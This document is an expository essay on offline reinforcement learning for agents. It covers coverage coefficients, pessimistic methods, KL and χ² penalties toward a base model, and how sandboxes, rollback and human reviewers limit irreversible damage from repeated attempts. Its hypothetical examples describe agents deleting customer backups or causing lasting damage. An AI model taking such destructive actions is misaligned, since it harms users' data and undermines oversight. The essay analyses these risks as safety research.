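Suppose a developer has a log of an old agent's runs and wants to learn a better policy from it, but nobody knows how well the log covers the best policy. Pessimistic methods, which rank policies by a lower confidence bound on their value, still produce a policy that performs comparably to every policy the data cover. But without a bound on coverage, the developer can't calculate how far that policy may fall short of the best one.

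### How a pessimistic method chooses

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, analyze a choice among *A* actions based on *N* records, with rewards between 0 and 1. The method takes each action's average reward and subtracts a penalty that shrinks as records of that action accumulate:

$$\hat r(a)-\sqrt{\frac{\log(2A/\delta)}{2N(a)}}$$

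*N*(*a*) is the number of records of action *a* in the log. An action with no records gets an average of 0 and a penalty of 1. The method chooses the action with the highest average after subtracting the penalty.

Suppose an agent can restore a failed service by any of four procedures, and the log contains 10,000 runs. The bounds in the table all hold simultaneously with 95% confidence.

| Procedure | Logged runs | Observed success | Lower bound | Upper bound |
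|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | 9,000 | 60% | 58% | 62% |
| Reinstall | 990 | 75% | 70% | 80% |
| Patch | 10 | 90% | 40% | 100% |
| Migrate | 0 | unknown | 0% | 100% |

The method chooses to reinstall. If all the bounds are right, the chosen procedure is at least as good as its lower bound, which is at least as high as any other procedure's lower bound. So the choice falls short of any given procedure by at most twice that procedure's penalty, which is about 3 percentage points for restarting. This calculation uses the number of records, which anyone can count, instead of a coverage coefficient.

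The coefficient enters when we want to predict those counts before seeing the log. If the behavior policy takes the comparator action with probability 1/*C*, about *N*/*C* records will contain it. Allowing for bad luck by halving this number leads to a guarantee of the same form as the earlier one for a cautious method. In the version of Rashidinejad and colleagues, it reads

$$r(a)-r(\hat a)\;\le\;2\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(2A/\delta)}{N}}$$

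with probability at least 1 − 2δ, provided that *N* is at least 8*C* log(1/δ). It applies to every comparator with that comparator's own *C*, so a developer who doesn't know *C* has a true statement with an unknown number in it.

In the example, the developer can still certify that reinstalling works at least 70% of the time. But migrating could work every time, so the developer can only conclude that reinstalling is at most 30 percentage points worse than the best procedure, and only because no success rate exceeds 100%.

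Knowing *C* would also help in choosing a method. If the best action makes up 80% of the log, picking the most common action has an expected shortfall of at most about 2 × 10^−10 after 100 records, far below the pessimistic bound. If the best action makes up 40% and a worse one 60%, the same rule almost always picks the worse one. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that, with a single state, no setting of the penalty makes the pessimistic method optimal in both kinds of case. With several states, the method does adapt to the unknown coverage.

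### From single actions to agents

Counting records doesn't work for an agent whose state is its complete history. Almost every history occurs at most once, and the penalty for an action with one record is greater than 1. All lower bounds are then at or below zero, so the method has no basis for choosing an action.

Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid counting. For each candidate policy, their method keeps all the value functions that are consistent with the log, up to a tolerance for noise. It finds the lowest value that any of these functions gives the policy at the start of the task, then chooses the policy for which this lowest value is highest. If the available functions can represent the relevant values and the one-step updates used to fit them, the shortfall relative to a covered comparator is at most on the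 order of

$$\frac{V}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(FP/\delta)}{n}}$$

where *V* is the largest possible value, *F* and *P* are the numbers of candidate functions and policies, and *n* is the number of logged steps. For comparators that the log covers only in part, another term measures how much the remaining value functions disagree about the uncovered part.

The old agent always covers itself with a coefficient of 1. If its policy is among the candidates, the learned policy therefore can't be much worse than the old agent, even when nothing is known about the coverage of any other policy. The allowed gap may still be large, though. With an effective horizon of 50 steps, values between 0 and 1, and a logarithmic term equal to 1,000, it takes about a billion logged steps to bring the bound on that gap down to 0.05, ignoring constant factors.

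For agents, the developer usually doesn't know which better policies the log covers or how good they are. Estimating their values has the same problems as other evaluation from logs, such as trajectory ratios that put nearly all the weight on one run.

### Two environments with the same log

No method can remove the dependence on coverage, because two environments that differ only in the result of an unlogged action produce the same log. Suppose a logged action is worth 0.5 in both environments, and an action the behavior policy never took is worth 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second.

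A learning method that uses only the log must therefore choose the second action with the same probability *q* in both environments. Its average shortfall is (1 − *q*)/2 in the first, where the second action is better, and *q*/2 in the second. These add up to 0.5, so the shortfall is at least 0.25 in at least one environment, however long the log is.

A pessimistic method sets *q* to zero, so it loses nothing if the unknown action is bad and 0.5 if the action is good. This is sensible for someone who wants to do no worse than the old agent, but the limit still applies.

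The result is almost the same if the old agent could have taken the second action but rarely did. An action that occurs once in a million runs is absent from 100,000 runs with probability

$$(1-10^{-6})^{100{,}000}\approx 90\%$$

so every method still has an expected shortfall of at least about 0.23 in one of the two environments. The coverage coefficient is finite here, at one million, but that is no help with a log of this size. A 95% chance of seeing the action even once takes about three million runs. More generally, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that for any *C* of at least 2, no method can guarantee a shortfall below the order of √(*C*/*N*).

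A known bound on coverage would settle the question. If the developer knew that the old agent took the best action at least one time in ten, that action would be missing from at most about one in 38,000 logs of 100 runs. An action missing from the log would then almost certainly not be the best, so the developer could rule out the environment in which it is. The log can't supply that bound because it is the same in both environments.

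### The uncertainty estimates must be right

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, prove a guarantee that assumes no coverage at all. At each step *h*, their method subtracts a penalty Γ from the estimated value of an action. If the penalty is at least as large as the estimation error for every state and action, the shortfall is at most

$$2\sum_{h}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big]$$

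The average is over the states and actions that the optimal policy visits, so computing the bound would require knowing that policy. Coverage affects the bound through the penalties Γ, which are large when the data cover those states and actions poorly. Jin and colleagues also prove that no method can avoid this dependence in general. They call the result a "best effort", meaning the best anyone can do with the available data.

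The condition on the penalty is hard to meet. Jin and colleagues verify it for models that are linear in known features and for kernel models, which generalize them. In the linear case, the penalty for an action depends on how common its features are in the log. When each state-action pair has its own feature, the penalty is proportional to 1/√(n + 1), where n is the number of records of that pair.

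If the features are wrong, the method's lower bound may exceed the true value. Suppose the old agent ran the earlier cleanup command 990 times on test databases and 10 times in production. If the features don't distinguish the two, the penalty in production is based on 1,000 records instead of 10. It is then about nine times too small and understates the uncertainty about running the command in production.

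The theorem also assumes that the log comes from the environment where the new policy will act. If a tool has changed since the log was collected, a penalty that was large enough for the old environment may be too small for the new one.

### What staying close to the base model buys

Developers rarely compute such confidence bounds for language models. Instead, they commonly train with a penalty for moving away from the base model:

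$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r]-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})$$

The hat marks the estimated reward. We don't need to know how well the base model covers the best policy, because the penalty limits how far the learned policy can move from the base model's usual behavior. The amount of protection depends on how distance is measured.

Suppose the base model takes a certain harmful action in one run in a million. A new policy within a KL divergence of 10 nats from the base model can take it in 76% of runs. If the ratio of a run's probability under the new policy to its probability under the base model averages at most 100 over the new policy's runs, the new policy takes the action in at most 1% of runs. If that ratio is at most 100 for every run, the new policy takes the action in at most one run in 10,000.

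Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, penalize the average ratio through the χ² divergence, as pessimistic sampling does. They study learning from pairs of base-model responses with the better one marked. Their method, χPO, changes one function in DPO, a common algorithm for such data, to penalize both the χ² and KL divergences. For rewards between 0 and *R*, the optimal policy with a KL penalty alone can make a response up to about e^(*R*/β) times as likely as the base model does. With both penalties, the limit is on the order of 1 + *R*/β. For *R* = 1 and β = 0.05, e^(*R*/β) is about 485 million and 1 + *R*/β is 21.

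#### An example with two unlogged actions

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four actions. The base model takes a safe action, worth 0.5, half the time. Two rare actions each have probability 1/(2*n*), where *n* is the number of logged pairs. One is worth 1 and the other 0, and the learner has to infer which from the log. The fourth action is worth 0 and has the remaining probability. For large *n*, there is about a 13% chance that neither rare action appears in the log. The data then provide no evidence about which one is worth 1, and the reward model may rate the worthless one at 1.

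The next table shows how often the resulting policies take the safe action and the overrated one when this happens with *n* = 1,000.

| β | KL penalty: safe | KL penalty: overrated | Combined penalty: safe | Combined penalty: overrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0% | 100% | 99% | 1.2% |
| 0.05 | 4% | 96% | 99% | 0.5% |
| 0.15 | 94% | 2.6% | 86% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.2% | 62% | 0.1% |

With a KL penalty, a small β puts nearly all the probability on the overrated action, while a large β leaves too much on the fourth action, which is worthless. At the best β between these extremes, the policy takes the safe action 94% of the time. The combined penalty allows a small β without concentrating the policy on the overrated action, because that action can become only about 10 or 20 times as likely as under the base model.

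#### The price of not knowing coverage

The guarantee for χPO has the same three terms as the one for pessimistic sampling, with 1/*n* in place of the reward model's squared error. With the right β, the shortfall relative to a comparator with average coefficient *C* is at most on the order of √(*C*/*n*), apart from factors for the reward range and the number of candidate policies. Choosing that β requires knowing *C*. If *C* is unknown, setting β to the order of 1/√*n* still gives a bound on the order of *C*/√*n* for all comparators at once. For *C* = 100, the second bound is ten times as large as the first, and matching the first takes 100 times as much data.

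These results treat a response as a single action. For an agent, the limit on the ratio has to apply to complete runs, because small differences at each turn multiply.

#### Changes that the penalty misses

The penalty also doesn't protect against changes in the tasks. In *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, Tang, Chen and He (2026) multiply the reward model's error by a coverage coefficient, which they split into one factor for the change in policy and another for the change in prompts. If a type of prompt makes up 1% of the labelled data but 20% of actual use, the second factor is about 2.2, even if the policy hasn't changed.

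Tang and colleagues also consider the common practice of clipping the log ratios in the KL penalty to keep training stable. A very unusual response then receives no larger penalty than a moderately unusual one. The trained agents' successful runs on Terminal-Bench had an average log ratio of 228 nats. With a limit of 10 nats, a run with that log ratio would count as 10. Clipping therefore weakens the penalty for the runs with the worst coverage.

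### Closeness to a flawed base model

The penalty is zero for a policy identical to the base model, whatever the base model does. Suppose the base model deletes a customer's backup in 2% of its runs. If the reward counts this as a failure, training can remove it by moving the policy only 0.02 nats from the base model. If the reward doesn't account for the deletions, the penalty does nothing to remove them. Training may even make them more common, for instance if deleting the backup frees disk space and helps the task succeed. A limit of 10 on the probability ratio would still allow deletions in 20% of runs.

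The same limit also restricts improvement, because staying close to the base model keeps both rare mistakes and rare good solutions rare. If the base model handles a task correctly once in 1,000 runs, a policy that stays within a factor of 10 of the base model's probabilities succeeds at most 1% of the time.

Developers may intend the base model to stand in for a person they trust, but it only approximates that person. A trusted engineer might never delete a backup, so a policy that did so would have an infinite KL divergence from the engineer's behavior. But 10,000 of the engineer's decisions can't establish that the engineer would never do it, so a model trained on them might give the deletion a probability of one in 10,000. A policy that always deletes the backup then has a KL divergence of only 9.2 nats from the model.

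*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) proposes closing this gap with a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model of the trusted person assigns it. The paper proves that a KL penalty toward a sufficiently cautious imitator is at least as strong as one toward the trusted person. Because the plausible models can assign different probabilities, the imitator's probabilities may add up to less than one. The agent must be able to use the remainder to refuse and ask for help, since otherwise there may be no policy that stays close to the imitator.

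### Attempts that cannot be undone

Search avoids some of these problems because it needs only one good attempt. But best-of-N assumes that one can check every attempt and discard the failures. If an agent deletes data or sends money, discarding its run does not undo the effects.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability 1%, causes irreversible damage with probability 2%, and otherwise fails harmlessly. If attempts continue regardless of damage, 459 of them give a 99% chance of at least one success and a 99.99% chance of causing damage at least once.

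| Attempts | At least one success | At least one instance of damage | Success and no damage | Success before any damage, if the agent stops at either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 18% | 8% | 9% |
| 40 | 33% | 55% | 15% | 23% |
| 100 | 63% | 87% | 9% | 32% |
| 459 | 99% | 99.99% | 0.01% | 33% |

If the agent makes all the attempts even after it succeeds, the chance of a success without damage peaks at 15% with 40 attempts and then falls. Stopping at the first success helps, but on each attempt damage is twice as likely as success, so damage comes first two times out of three. No number of attempts can raise the chance of a success without damage above one third.

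In general, if *p* is the probability of success per attempt and *d* the probability of damage, damage comes first with probability *d*/(*p* + *d*). The inverse success probability, 1/*p*, which measured coverage for a search, doesn't account for damage. An agent that succeeds half the time and does damage 2% of the time has about a 4% chance of doing damage first, because it needs few attempts. An agent that succeeds 1% of the time would need a damage rate of about one in 10,000 attempts to reduce that chance to 1%.

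Training can therefore make an agent safer by making it succeed sooner, as long as the damage per attempt doesn't increase. The results of Zhu and colleagues are a reason for caution. When they trained an agent on multi-turn programming tasks, the average reward for complete runs rose by 0.331, but the average quality of single steps fell by 0.097. The trained agent was good at recovering from errors, but this is of little use after an irreversible error, though the benchmarks didn't include irreversible damage.

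### Making retries safe again

A sandbox restores the assumption behind Best-of-N by letting the agent fail in a copy of the environment. Chen, Chi and colleagues contrast learning from a fixed log with learning from a simulator that lets the learner try any action in any state. In the example of the two environments with the same log, trying the missing action once in a faithful sandbox would show which environment is real.

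The developer can make all 459 attempts in a sandboxed copy of the environment and carry out only a successful run in the real one. Even if the copy omits whatever causes the damage, the real environment is exposed to only one attempt. However, the risk from that attempt may be higher than 2%, because the run was chosen for its success. If half of the successful runs use a shortcut whose damage the sandbox doesn't show, the risk is 50%.

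The 2026 evidence is most encouraging for command-line work, where Gonuguntla's rebuilt containers were almost perfectly faithful. Simulators based on language models, such as those tested in *EnvSimBench*, are much less reliable when an action changes something, so they may well fail to show the damage that the sandbox was meant to reveal. Both experiments measured how faithful the copies were, not whether using them prevents damage in deployment.

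Rollback instead lets the agent act in the real environment and restores an earlier state when something goes wrong. It works for files and many databases, but it can't unsend an email or make a leaked password secret again. Somebody also has to notice the damage while the saved state still exists.

A person can also approve risky actions before the agent takes them. The next table shows how these measures would affect the agent with a 1% chance of success and a 2% chance of damage, using illustrative success rates for the measures.

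| Protection | Lasting damage per attempt | After 459 attempts | Before the first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 99.99% | 67% |
| A reviewer stops 95% of damaging actions | 0.1% | 37% | 9% |
| Rollback reverses 99% of damage | 0.02% | 9% | 2% |
| Both, if their failures are independent | 0.001% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Even a very good reviewer leaves a considerable risk if the agent makes hundreds of attempts. At three requests per attempt, the reviewer would have to make 1,377 decisions over 459 attempts, and a tired reviewer may catch fewer than 95% of the damaging actions.

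*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen, 2020) gives a theoretical reason to ask for help. Its learner considers a set of possible models of the world, plans for the worst of them, and may hand a decision to a mentor. Under an assumption about the models it considers, a sufficiently pessimistic learner avoids causing any unprecedented event with probability at least 1 − δ, even if its designers can't list the events that worry them. In the limit, its value is at least the mentor's, and the probability of asking falls toward zero. This addresses actions missing from the data, because the mentor supplies information that a fixed log lacks. But the learner is idealized, and the theorem doesn't cover a reviewer who approves a harmful action by mistake.

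### Why agents may do better than the bounds

Most coverage bounds are sufficient conditions, so a policy can work well even when they guarantee nothing. The lower bounds show that every method fails in some environment, but the developer's own environment may be much easier. Chen, Chi and colleagues acknowledge that sharp and complete results exist only for relatively basic settings. The lack of a useful bound for language model agents is therefore partly due to gaps in the theory.

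Probability ratios can also greatly exaggerate how different two situations are. Xie and colleagues instead compare the candidate value functions' errors under the target policy with their errors on the logged data. Suppose an agent has never edited a certain repository but has made thousands of similar edits in others. The probability ratio for the new repository is infinite, but if every candidate function treats the new edits and the logged ones alike, its errors on both are the same and the error ratio is 1.

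In the two-environment example, this means assuming that the missing action resembles a logged one closely enough to have the same value. The assumption excludes one of the environments, as a coverage bound would. Xie and colleagues point out that, for linear models, we can check from the data whether the log covers all the features, whereas we can't verify assumptions about concentrability. But that check doesn't show whether the features capture everything that matters, as the cleanup command illustrates.

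For example, Zhu and colleagues trained agents that outperformed their base models when they had enough turns, even though the trajectory ratios were far too large for any useful guarantee. This shows that a very large ratio is a poor reason to predict failure. The agents learned from fresh runs throughout training, so the result isn't evidence that an agent can learn equally well from a fixed log.

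Developers can establish good average performance by testing, without any theory of coverage, but ruling out rare damage takes far more runs. The agent with a 1% success rate needed a damage rate below one in 10,000. Showing that with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 runs without damage, in an environment where any damage would be visible but harmless.
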